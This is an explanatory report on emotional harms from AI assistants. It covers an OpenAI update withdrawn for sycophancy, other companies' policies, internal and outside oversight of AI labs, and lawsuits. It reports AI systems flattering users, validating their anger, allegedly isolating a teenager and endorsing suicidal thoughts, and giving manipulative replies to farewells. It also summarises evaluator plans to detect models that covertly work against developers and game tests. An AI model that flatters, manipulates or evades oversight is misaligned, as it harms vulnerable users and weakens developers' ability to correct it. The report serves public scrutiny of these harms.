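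This reasoning is convincing for most uses. A man who needs help understanding his lab results wants a clear explanation and good questions to ask his doctor. If ChatGPT provides them, he will probably return with his next results, though probably not if he finds out it got something wrong.

A return visit is better evidence of usefulness than a thumbs-up, since it takes more effort and comes later, but it doesn't rule out flattery. Users came back more often to HH, an update that OpenAI withdrew because it told people what they wanted to hear. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes the company's explanation that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". OpenAI also acknowledged that the update could validate doubts, fuel anger and urge impulsive actions.

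A company can also prompt the visits it counts. Users can now exchange text messages with their dots, and OpenAI says a dot "will also text you proactively with updates that may be relevant for you". A message about a cancelled train is useful, but if OpenAI counts a reply as a return visit, its count will partly reflect how often its software starts the conversation.

OpenAI intends "healthy engagement" to exclude bad reasons for returning to ChatGPT. Its work on emotional reliance distinguishes it from patterns such as exclusive attachment at the expense of relationships, wellbeing or obligations. That description covers a parent who neglects their children to talk to ChatGPT, but probably not a woman who consults it twice a week because it always takes her side against her sister, although she may be getting worse advice each time.

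Anthropic uses a similar idea. Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to be engaging only in the way that "a trusted friend who ..." is, and point out that we don't return to such friends out of compulsion. This describes the goal better than a count of visits does, but it doesn't provide a way to measure it. A company could ask people a week or a month later whether a conversation had helped and whether they were glad of the time they spent. Their answers would still be subjective, but people would have had time to reflect after the conversation ended.

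### Users can choose the personality

Customisation was already one of OpenAI's commitments when it published *Sharing the latest Model Spec* in February 2025. After users complained that GPT-5 was cold, Altman's answer was to let them choose how ChatGPT behaved. He wrote in October 2025 that it should use lots of emoji or act like a friend if a user wanted that, "but only if you want it, not because we are usage-maxxing".

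No single tone will suit every user, or even the same user at work and at home. Letting people choose also avoids some of the anger that OpenAI caused when it replaced GPT-4o without asking. The main danger is that a user who wants a gentler assistant gets a less truthful one by accident. On paper, the Model Spec handles this sensibly. It lets the model infer from context what tone a user prefers, but keeps truthfulness and objectivity in place unless the user explicitly asks for something else.

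A user who selects "Friendly" can't tell from the label how her version behaves, because that depends on how it was trained. Several ways of making a model warmer have also made it less accurate or more flattering. If a company wants to defend itself by pointing to her choice, it should publish scores for sycophancy and emotional reliance for each setting, not just the default.

Letting users choose also does little for those who never open the settings. GG's users, for example, got its flattery by default. People with the fewest friends may well be among those keenest to have an assistant that acts like a friend, so the riskiest setting could attract the users most vulnerable to it. That is a reason to test the friendly setting more thoroughly than the others, but not enough reason to remove it, since these users may also gain the most comfort from it.

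### A rival would fill the gap

Companies seldom say in public that they make an assistant warmer because a less careful company would otherwise do it. Anthropic uses a version of this argument in its constitution to justify building powerful AI at all. It argues that if such AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others. Applied to companionship, the argument would be that a lonely man turned away by a careful company will go to a careless one.

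OpenAI did face that pressure. When Altman announced the plan for erotica, xAI had already given Grok a companion mode with a highly sexualised anime character called Ani. Nolan cites an estimate by the investment firm Ark Invest that adult-focused AI platforms had taken 14.5% of a market previously dominated by the subscription site OnlyFans, up from 1.5% a year earlier. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told her that OpenAI was "between a bit of a rock and a hard place" because users were demanding emotional engagement.

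How much the argument justifies depends on how many people would switch and how much worse the rival is. Suppose a company's companion feature seriously harms a share h of its users, a rival's harms a share r, and a share s of users would move to the rival if the company dropped the feature. Dropping it reduces the total harm when:

s × r < h

If a rival's product is twice as harmful, dropping the feature reduces total harm as long as fewer than half the users switch to it. This leaves out the comfort that people lose if they don't switch, which also counts.

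A company can usually keep the feature and make it safer. In an invented example, a company has a million users. Its feature harms 1,000 of them, and a rival's would harm 2,000. The company adds safeguards that halve the harm but annoy a tenth of users so much that they switch to the rival. Of the 900,000 who stay, 450 are harmed, and of the 100,000 who leave, 200 are harmed, so the total falls from 1,000 to 650. With these numbers, the safeguards reduce total harm as long as fewer than a third of users leave.

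So the argument depends on evidence that users leave in large numbers, and there is little in OpenAI's recent history. After Turley complained in his Code Orange that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, ChatGPT's weekly audience grew by half in less than a year. Safer models evidently didn't ruin the business, though this isn't a clean test because OpenAI had also made its newer models friendlier in the meantime.

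Altman has said that OpenAI can turn down some growth. In an August 2025 podcast, he said he was proud that it had not added a "sex bot avatar" to ChatGPT, which he thought would increase growth or revenue but conflict with the company's long-term goal. "But sometimes we do get tempted," he added. Two months later, he announced the plan to allow erotica. He didn't strictly contradict himself, since letting adults request a sexual story differs from building a character to attract them, but OpenAI had clearly become more permissive about sexual content.

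### Companies under similar pressure chose differently

Meta's written rules were once far more permissive than OpenAI's. In August 2025 Reuters described an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", which set out what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training its chatbots. Reuters reported that the rules allowed chatbots to engage a child in "romantic or sensual" conversation (carried by Global News as *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*). According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved it.

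Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, called the examples "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and said the company had removed them. He also admitted that Meta had enforced its ban on such conversations with minors inconsistently. Meta didn't defend the rules by appealing to freedom or competition. It is hard to accept that the examples were just an error when so many departments had approved the document. Meta removed the passages after Reuters sent it questions and before the story appeared. Senator Markey's office complained that Meta changed the rules only once Reuters had made them public, which isn't strictly accurate, but Meta did act because outsiders had found them.

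The failure with HH was that OpenAI's training and launch decisions departed from its published rules, which already barred its models from flattering people. At Meta, the rules themselves were bad, so a chatbot could have followed them perfectly and still harmed a child. Outsiders can catch bad rules much more easily when companies publish them.

Meta has since become stricter with teenagers. In January 2026 it paused their access to its AI characters (Oreskovic, 2026). According to Engadget's *Meta is temporarily pulling teens' access from its AI chatbot characters*, the pause was to last until a new version with parental controls was ready, and it also covered people who said they were adults but whom Meta's software flagged as likely teenagers. Teenagers could still use the main Meta AI assistant. Leaving it available makes sense if the characters are the main danger, but teenagers can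 confide in a general assistant too.

In July, Meta announced that it would alert parents when a teenager's AI chats suggest a risk of suicide (ABC News, *Meta says it will alert parents*, 2026). Hutchinson's *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app* (2026) reports a further change on 5 October. Parents who turn on supervision in the app can see the topics their teenager has asked about in the past seven days, but not the conversations. They can also replace the default "13+" setting with a more restrictive one.

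Meta gives parents more information than OpenAI, whose parental controls send alerts but no regular list of topics. A list might help a worried mother start a conversation before there is an emergency, but it would also tell a hostile father that his daughter has been asking about sexuality or abuse. Meta's approach gives teenagers less privacy, and evidence from families is needed to show whether it makes teenagers safer.

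Character.AI went further in October 2025, when families were already suing it, by announcing that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by late November. It acknowledged concerns that such chat might affect teenagers even if its content filters worked perfectly. The step was striking because open-ended chat is the company's main product and its characters were so popular with teenagers. It also shows the limits of the argument about rivals, since Character.AI gave up users whom rival companies would have welcomed. The lawsuits may have made it more expensive to keep those users than to lose them.

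In August 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's consumer AI division, published an essay called *We must build AI for people; not to be a person*. He argued that developers could soon build AI that seems conscious by combining memory, an empathetic personality and claims of inner experience. People would then become attached to it and campaign for its rights, whether or not it felt anything. He wanted companies to avoid giving assistants such traits. That would prevent a companion from making a user feel guilty about leaving, but an assistant that claims no feelings could still flatter her. Two months later Microsoft gave its Copilot assistant Mico, an optional animated face that reacts to what the user says. An animated face isn't a claim to consciousness, but it may encourage some people to imagine that the assistant is conscious.

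Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, is meant to avoid both excessive caution and dependence. It tells Claude to give weight to users' long-term flourishing and to respect their right to make decisions about their own lives. It treats unhelpful answers as a real downside, and it warns against training Claude to always recommend professional help when someone discusses their feelings, because the model might learn to care more about "covering myself" than about the person. This is a sensible worry, and some of the hotline messages that ChatGPT showed to teenagers asking about ADHD illustrate it.

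OpenAI and Anthropic would probably both want an assistant to encourage the lonely man to see people. They differ more in how they want the assistant to decide what to do. OpenAI wants its models to follow a ranked set of instructions and doesn't want them to pursue the good of humanity on their own initiative. Anthropic relies more on Claude's judgement about what would be good for the user. OpenAI's approach makes it easier to predict what the assistant will do and to point out when it breaks a rule. Anthropic's may work better in situations that no rule anticipates, but if Claude misjudges someone, it is harder to say which commitment Anthropic has broken.

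Neither OpenAI's Model Spec nor Anthropic's constitution guarantees the behaviour it describes. OpenAI says it usually writes the Model Spec to describe behaviour up to three months ahead of its current models. When Anthropic published the constitution, it warned in *Claude's new constitution* that Claude's outputs might not always live up to it. The table compares each company's policy or product choice with some evidence of what its products did.

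| Company | Policy or product choice | Observed behaviour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Broad freedom for adults, safety first for teenagers (September 2025) | New voice models failed 18 to 22% of its emotional reliance tests on real recordings (2026) |
| Anthropic | No fostering of reliance that isn't in the user's interest (January 2026) | Sycophancy in 25% of conversations seeking relationship guidance, later halved on such questions (2026) |
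| Meta | AI characters paused for teenagers (January 2026), topics visible to parents in its AI app (October 2026) | Inconsistent enforcement of its rules on minors, by its own admission (August 2025) |
| xAI | Companions for sexual role play (2025) | The most permissive of the large companies, according to Axios (October 2025) |
| Character.AI | No open-ended chat for under-18s (announced October 2025) | Manipulative replies to 26.5% of farewells in an audit (2025) |
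| Microsoft | AI shouldn't seem conscious (August 2025) | An optional animated face for Copilot (October 2025) |

The evidence in the last column comes from different tests and dates, so readers can't use it to rank the companies. Some of it also predates the policy listed beside it.

These companies compete for many of the same users yet chose different policies, so competition can't have forced any one of those policies on them. But some have less to lose from restraint than others. Anthropic earns much of its money from businesses and Microsoft sells a lot of software to employers, and these customers have little use for a flirtatious assistant. Meta and Character.AI became stricter with teenagers after journalists or families exposed problems. OpenAI has more to lose than Anthropic from an assistant that consumers find cold, so its promises to put users' interests first are harder to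 keep and more important to check.

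## Can a company's own checks restrain it?

When OpenAI launched HH in April 2025, it had written rules against flattery and a team that had noticed the problem, but neither stopped the launch. Some checks work only while little is at stake, so it helps to ask four questions about each one:

- Is it independent? The people who judge a product shouldn't profit from its launch or answer to those who do.
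- Does it see the relevant data? For emotional harm, that means test results and evidence of how heavy users fare over months.
- Can it block a decision, or only advise?
- Are its findings public? If they aren't, the company can ignore them without anyone noticing.

The Model Behavior team talked to HH before the update launched, so the team had some of the data. But its members worked for OpenAI, they couldn't block the launch, and the public learned of their worries only afterwards.

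A check can fail one of these tests and still be useful. An assessor who can't stop a launch can publish an embarrassing report, and a committee that can stop a launch can use data that others collected. The table roughly assesses six checks. OpenAI has all six and Anthropic has several.

| Check | Independent? | Sees the data? | Can block a launch? | Findings public? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
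| Behaviour specification | No, the company writes it | No, somebody has to compare it with the product | No | The rules are |
| Expert council | Partly, the company picks the members | What the company shows it | No | Only through press reports |
| Board safety committee | Partly | It can ask, but has no known staff | Yes, on "safety and security" | Very few |
| Public benefit corporation status | No | The directors can ask | The directors can | A yearly report by the company |
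| OpenAI's nonprofit foundation | Partly, most directors sit on both boards | Mostly through its safety committee | Yes, through the committee or by replacing the company's directors | Very few |
| Outside assessors | Mostly | Within an agreed scope | No | Yes, after redactions |

A behaviour specification is useful because outsiders can hold a company to it. But written rules alone don't stop a launch, as the HH case shows, and a company can change them. OpenAI changed one that it had adopted after an early dispute about Replika.

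### The dispute over Replika

Replika ran on OpenAI's language model in 2020. It boomed during the pandemic, and OpenAI's safety and policy researchers began to look at it more closely. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, signs of dependence emerged when Replika started charging for erotic messages. OpenAI staff then argued, in memos and on Slack, about whether to keep supplying Replika.

The two companies stopped working together, and the ban on adult content followed in 2021. We don't know who made these decisions, or how much they were influenced by Gretchen Krueger and the others who had called the arrangement risky. These employees had good evidence but no power to block anything, and the argument stayed inside the company for years. The power belonged to whoever at OpenAI controlled access to the model. OpenAI probably lost little by using that power, because it was giving up one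 customer and had no consumer chatbot of its own to protect.

That power was also limited. OpenAI could stop supplying Replika but couldn't make it end erotic role play, which Replika kept offering until the Italian order of February 2023. Because the ban was OpenAI's own rule, its leaders could drop it when they changed their minds.

### The well-being council and erotic chat

Outside experts can improve a product when the company wants their help. On October 14, 2025, OpenAI introduced a council of outside researchers and clinicians. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) describes their job as advising the company and helping it define healthy use, and adds, "We remain responsible for the decisions we make." OpenAI had already consulted some of them on which parental controls to build first and how to word its messages to parents.

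Hours after OpenAI introduced the council, Altman announced on X that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults. He hadn't warned his staff, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. OpenAI said it would ask the council how erotica might affect users' wellbeing, but it had already promised the feature publicly.

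OpenAI briefed the council in January 2026, and the members unanimously objected. They argued that erotica could make users emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would find ways to access it. One member pointed to users who had died by suicide after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT, and warned that OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". OpenAI had already told the council that it planned to go ahead, and work continued. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* describes a text-only plan, which would have removed some of the risks but not emotional dependence. The public learned of the council's objection only through the Journal, weeks later.

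The launch had already slipped from December to the first quarter of 2026. In early March OpenAI delayed it again, saying it had higher priorities, and later that month it shelved the plan indefinitely. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) summarises the Financial Times' reporting on the reasons. Some employees doubted that the feature served OpenAI's mission. Engineers found that models trained on sexual material also produced illegal scenarios that were hard to filter out. The company's age prediction still made too many mistakes. Some investors asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside".

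OpenAI told the Financial Times that it would study the long-term effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding. The Decoder reported that people inside the company had also discussed dropping the project. On 6 September 2026, the project still had no launch date and ChatGPT still restricted erotic content, according to the Brazilian newspaper Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

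Altman could commit the company to a product in a single post, and the expert council couldn't stop it. OpenAI gave up the plan only after objections from people it depended on, the investors who fund it and the staff who would have built the feature. The council may have helped persuade the investors and staff, and technical problems might have delayed the launch anyway.

The investors reportedly argued that the feature wouldn't earn enough to justify the risk. Investors who reason this way protect users only from products with modest profits. A slightly warmer manner that raised daily use by 5% would probably earn more than erotica and attract less bad press, so the same investors might well support it.

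### The committee that can stop a release

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has the formal power to stop a release. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced that it would become an independent committee of the board, chaired by Zico Kolter, a machine learning researcher. In October 2025 OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a public purpose as well as shareholders' returns. A nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still controls the business, and the committee belongs to the foundation.

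The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the restructuring in return for several concessions. The committee can require the company to reduce a risk, if necessary by halting a release. On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits humanity, not shareholders' profits. If flattery counts as a safety issue, a director could not defend another HH by pointing out that it brings users back every day.

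In May 2026, Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the committee had formally asked for a delay twice. He said it had also delayed other models by requesting more information, and that nobody had resisted. Not For Private Gain (2026), a watchdog project by lawyers from two advocacy groups, finds this encouraging but points out that the public doesn't know when or why the committee acted. We therefore can't tell whether concerns about emotional harm have ever delayed a model.

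It isn't even clear that the committee's power covers emotional harm, because OpenAI hasn't publicly defined "safety and security". The company calls emotional reliance a safety risk, and its agreements with the attorneys general require it to keep reducing risks to teenagers. That is a good argument for including it. On the other hand, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company manages its most serious risks, names these key categories:

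- cybersecurity
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks
- harmful manipulation
- loss of control

A chatbot might count as manipulative if it pleads with users not to leave, but probably not if they stay up until three every morning because they enjoy talking to it.

The committee may also lack the people to look for such problems. In November 2025 Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode and a persistent critic of OpenAI, was "cautiously optimistic", particularly if the committee could hire staff (Fortune, 2025). Ten months later he signed Not For Private Gain's report, which found no public evidence that the committee had any staff. Its members are part-time directors, so they probably depend heavily on what the company tells them. Nobody outside knows whether OpenAI told them about earlier security lapses before its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face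 in July 2026. A slow rise in emotional reliance would be much easier to overlook than a cyberattack.

### How independent is the foundation?

The foundation can appoint and remove the company's directors. But nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign page critical of the company. Kolter was the only exception until Paul Christiano joined the foundation's board in September 2026. The OpenAI Foundation credits Christiano with early work on training models from human feedback. That technique can teach a model to flatter people, so he should understand the problem well.

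Suppose Kolter and Christiano wanted the foundation to replace the company's directors after a reckless launch. If the decision needed a simple majority of six votes, they would have to persuade at least four people who sit on both boards. Some of those four might have approved the launch.

The foundation also benefits when the company grows. Not For Private Gain puts the foundation's stake at close to $200 billion, so a 1% rise in the company's value is worth about $2 billion to it, twice the minimum it planned to spend in a year. This conflict of interest is less troubling than one involving private profit, because the money is for charitable purposes. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization", a description that leaves out the nonprofit's most important power.

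Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. Its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) assesses its progress under five headings and ends with comments from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to help keep the company to its mission. One heading covers prosperity and "human flourishing", but none is specifically about people who confide in Claude. OpenAI must also publish a yearly report on its mission, but it had not published its first by September 2026. These reports give critics claims to check, but the companies write them and choose most of the content.

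### Outside assessors inside the companies

In September 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic and OpenAI promised independent evaluators the kind of access their own employees have. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, had started work there (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that METR has six people inside the company and that Anthropic can't veto what they publish. Anthropic can still require some redactions (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

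Redactions can remove much of the evidence behind a report's conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from other developers. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions, so readers at least know how much they have to take on trust. A report on emotional harm might need fewer such cuts, since facts about lonely users would rarely help a rival build a stronger model, but it would have to protect users' privacy.

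OpenAI had already set out what it wanted from assessors. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, describes four areas and seven principles, which include giving the company time to fix problems before publication. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and named four organisations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes what most of them will do:

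- Apollo Research will look for models that covertly work against their developers, and check whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- METR will look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI also intends to have it test the systems that monitor its models.
- Goodfire will study models' internal workings, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers monitor and correct training.
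- Transluce will examine how well OpenAI's tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing what the developers wanted.

OpenAI's plan is narrower than Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's Slack (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Access to Slack matters particularly for emotional harm because the Model Behavior team discussed HH's flattery there. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

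Transluce staff will spend six weeks at OpenAI from early December, under terms set out in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. They take no payment from OpenAI, which helps their independence, but OpenAI must approve each of them and decides what they may see. Transluce will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so it couldn't warn the public about a new version before OpenAI releases it.

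Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months, with the right to explain publicly what limited its work. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it can't ask for a finding to be removed just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish a problem reported by an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo finds independent evidence of it. If an employee told Apollo that managers had overruled a warning, Apollo would therefore have a useful lead, but the public might never hear about it.

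Neither company has announced that any assessor can stop a launch. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such work "may not amount to much" if it has little influence on decisions. At OpenAI, Transluce could influence decisions through the Safety and Security Committee. It will give the committee its complete, unredacted findings and can bring it disputes about access or redactions. The committee could use this outside evidence to halt a release, and having it would partly make up for the committee's own lack of staff.

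But OpenAI hasn't announced emotional harm as a subject for any of the four. Its first assessments concentrate on models in training and in use inside the company, which is understandable after the attack on Hugging Face. METR's November report on Anthropic dealt with the speed of research for similar reasons. So both companies now let outsiders examine some of the most sensitive parts of their work without asking them to assess how the finished product affects its users.

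Transluce may still find something relevant. HH's flattery was close to reward hacking, so a review of OpenAI's tests could show whether they would catch another version like it. Transluce also has some of the right expertise from its work elsewhere on child safety and manipulation. But it describes six weeks of access to models, tests, safety documents and transcripts from training and evaluation. Finding out whether the lonely man was worse off by the spring would require users' consent and several more months.

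## What do courts and regulators now demand?

A lawsuit can force a company to disclose evidence that it hasn't agreed to show its outside assessors. During discovery, which comes before a trial, each side must hand over relevant documents. In OpenAI's case, those could include the Slack messages about HH's flattery.

Moen (2026), in *ai chatbot lawsuits*, a summary of court files published by an app maker, found that by 25 October 2026 no court had held a chatbot company liable for a death or an injury, and only one judge had ruled on the substance of such a case. Moen relied on federal court files and attorneys general's websites, so he could have missed a state court ruling. Most of the claims about the lawsuits below are allegations that no judge or jury has tested.

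### Five grounds for suing

The suits use old legal theories, most of them developed for physical products and advertising. The details vary between states.

| Legal theory | What the plaintiff must prove | What the company can answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defective design | The product was unreasonably dangerous as designed, and this caused the harm | A chatbot isn't a product, its replies are protected speech, or something else caused the harm |
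| Failure to warn | The company knew or should have known of a risk that ordinary users wouldn't recognise, and an adequate warning would have helped | The risk was unknown or obvious, or the company did warn people |
| Negligence | The company owed the person reasonable care, didn't take it, and so caused the harm | It took sensible precautions, or couldn't have foreseen what happened |
| Deceptive safety claims | The company made claims likely to mislead consumers about something that mattered to them | The claims were true, or too general for anyone to rely on |
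| Misuse of children's data | The company collected or used a child's data without the consent the law requires | It didn't know the user was a child, or a parent had agreed |

California courts use two tests for defective design. Under the first, a design is defective if the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. The parents in *Raine v. OpenAI* rely on this test, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), an article from a University of Minnesota law journal. Under the second, once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the harm, the company has to show that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

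That second test suits emotionally capable assistants because their warmth comforts many people but may endanger a few. A jury would consider whether a safer design was available at a reasonable cost. In prompting experiments, Pulipaka and colleagues reduced flattery without making the assistant colder, which would help a plaintiff. OpenAI could reply that the users were simulated and that nobody has shown the same change would have prevented a death.

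Negligence is about how the company behaved. One classic way to think about it, from an American appeal court ruling of 1947, is that a precaution was required if its burden, B, was less than the probability of harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L:

B < P × L

Suppose two more weeks of testing would cost a company $5 million, and skipping them would leave a one in ten chance that an update contributes to injuries worth $200 million. The expected harm, P × L, is then $20 million, which is more than the tests cost, so skipping them would be careless. These numbers are invented, and juries rarely do this calculation. In April 2025 OpenAI couldn't have estimated P, because it wasn't yet looking for distress in conversations. That may not help its defence, since a jury might consider it careless not to have looked.

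A failure-to-warn claim has a different weakness. The notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes covers factual errors, but not the risk that users will come to prefer it to their friends. Even if that notice is inadequate, a plaintiff would have to show that a better warning would have changed what the user did, which is hard if the user was already attached to ChatGPT.

### Raine v. OpenAI and the problem of causation

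Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025, after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) called it the first suit of its kind against the company. The parents allege that ChatGPT systematically isolated Adam from the people close to him. Drawing on the family's Senate testimony, Shi and colleagues describe the chatbot presenting itself as a truer confidant than Adam's brother. The Raines' *First Amended Complaint*, which also names Altman, alleges design defect and failure to warn, each under both strict product liability and negligence. Under strict liability, a manufacturer can be liable for a defective product even if it was careful.

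OpenAI answered in November 2025 that the death was "a tragedy" but "was not caused by ChatGPT", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). The company said Adam had told the chatbot he had had suicidal thoughts for several years before he first used it, and ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

The 100 referrals could help either side. They show that a safeguard worked repeatedly and that ChatGPT didn't simply encourage him. But they also suggest that the software detected the danger more than 100 times and continued the conversation. The Raines can argue that a reasonable company would have designed it to respond differently by the tenth referral.

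OpenAI also blamed misuse, arguing that Adam had broken its terms, which require users under 18 to have a parent's permission. In California, a user's own fault normally reduces the damages but doesn't defeat the claim. The argument also seems weaker against a teenager in crisis than against an adult who deliberately tricked the software. However, courts have traditionally been reluctant to hold anyone else responsible for a suicide, which makes the claim harder to win.

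The plaintiff usually has to show that the defect more likely than not contributed to the harm, and statistics alone will seldom do this. Suppose researchers find that a new version multiplies the rate of some crisis by R. If it only adds cases, the chance that any one case among its users is an extra one is:

(R − 1) ÷ R

In the earlier example of a small A/B test, a new version raised the rate of possible psychosis or mania by a fifth. R was therefore 1.2, and the chance that any given case was due to the new version was 0.2 ÷ 1.2, or about 17%. The version would have produced 112,000 extra cases a week, but none of the 672,000 people affected could show from that 17% alone that the version probably caused their case. The chance passes 50% only when the rate more than doubles.

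This is why families rely heavily on transcripts. It also makes private lawsuits badly suited to harm that is small for each user but affects millions. The woman whose assistant keeps siding with her against her sister would struggle to prove that the assistant caused the estrangement, or to put a monetary value on it.

A newer case may be a clearer test of causation. Tech Justice Law (2026), an organisation that represents plaintiffs, filed suit in October for the family of Mathias Habib, who died by suicide at 15. The complaint alleges that he had no history of mental health problems and that ChatGPT, unprompted, led him into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering. The organisation says a police investigation found no family or emotional cause. If the evidence supports this account, OpenAI couldn't point to years of earlier risk, as it does in Adam Raine's case.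 It could still argue that investigators often can't find the reason for a suicide.

### The California cases

Seven more families and users sued OpenAI in November 2025. Tech Justice Law's *November 2025 Tech Litigation Roundup* (2025) described the suits as the possible start of a mass action. In February 2026 a San Francisco court coordinated twelve cases, including the Raines', according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told people how to harm themselves.

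The court's order, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), brings together lawsuits filed in different counties. The cases remain separate, but a single judge can manage them and settle shared questions, such as which of OpenAI's documents the plaintiffs may see. This coordination may matter as much as any verdict for evidence about emotional harm, because each family could otherwise afford to examine only a little of how OpenAI trained and tested GPT-4o.

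Tech Justice Law expects the Habib case to join this proceeding, along with two suits it filed at the same time for Mariah Hill and Garrett Works. Both suits allege that months of manipulation by ChatGPT led to psychosis, from which Hill and Works are now recovering. Because they survived, they can testify about what they believed and when, which may help prove causation.

OpenAI has lost some procedural arguments. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and himself, allegedly after ChatGPT fed his delusions, and his estate sued OpenAI in federal court. OpenAI argued that the court should drop the suit because the family had also sued in California's state courts. Judge Richard Seeborg refused on 13 April 2026, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. He didn't decide whether the allegations are true.

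Courts can move much faster when someone is in immediate danger. In April 2026 a woman asked a San Francisco court to keep her ex-boyfriend off ChatGPT, saying that he had recently left a mental health facility and would use the chatbot to plan threats and violence. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports that the judge ordered OpenAI to keep his account blocked and to give her lawyers his chat logs within days. The order did not change ChatGPT itself. OpenAI said it had suspended the account the day before she sued, as soon as it learned of the situation, but her lawyer said the company had refused to act for months.

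### Is a chatbot's reply a product or speech?

The one substantive ruling came in a case against Character.AI. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued the company, its two founders, Google and Google's parent Alphabet in federal court in Florida, alleging that the app had caused her 14-year-old son's death.

The defendants argued that the app wasn't a product and that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred every claim. Futurism explains that technology companies want courts to treat their software as a service, like electricity, rather than a product, like a car, because product liability covers only products. Google added that it had only invested in Character.AI and supplied it with services.

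Judge Anne Conway let most of the case continue on 20 May 2025. As Moen explains, the judge accepted that Character.AI could invoke its users' right to receive speech, but was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at that stage. She treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app itself, such as the alleged lack of age checks and of tools for reporting problems, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in it. She dismissed the claims against Alphabet and the claim that the defendants had inflicted emotional distress on purpose.

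This distinction is easy to apply to missing age checks, which have nothing to do with what a character says, but harder to apply to flattery. A plaintiff could call HH's flattery a design defect because it came from giving users' approval too much weight in training. OpenAI could answer that users encountered the flattery only as words, and that a court would be punishing the company for being too agreeable. Both descriptions are accurate. The plaintiff's seems to fit better because the flattery was a side effect of training, not an opinion anyone at OpenAI wanted to express, but no court has settled the question.

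OpenAI is using similar defences in a suit over the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, in which a widow alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. OpenAI argues that it couldn't have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The widow replies that the First Amendment doesn't protect OpenAI from the suit, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. A ruling on free speech in that case could also affect the emotional harm cases.

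### How the Character.AI cases ended

Garcia's case never went to trial. All parties agreed in principle to settle in January 2026, and she dropped the suit on 15 October and cannot refile it. Moen found that three other family suits ended the same month. One plaintiff's notice described a "global settlement" with numerous claimants, which a California court had approved in July.

The settlement terms aren't in the court file, so the public can't tell what the families received or whether the company promised to change anything. Settling spared the families years of litigation about their children's deaths. But it left no precedent on whether a chatbot's replies are speech, and no public findings about how the product worked.

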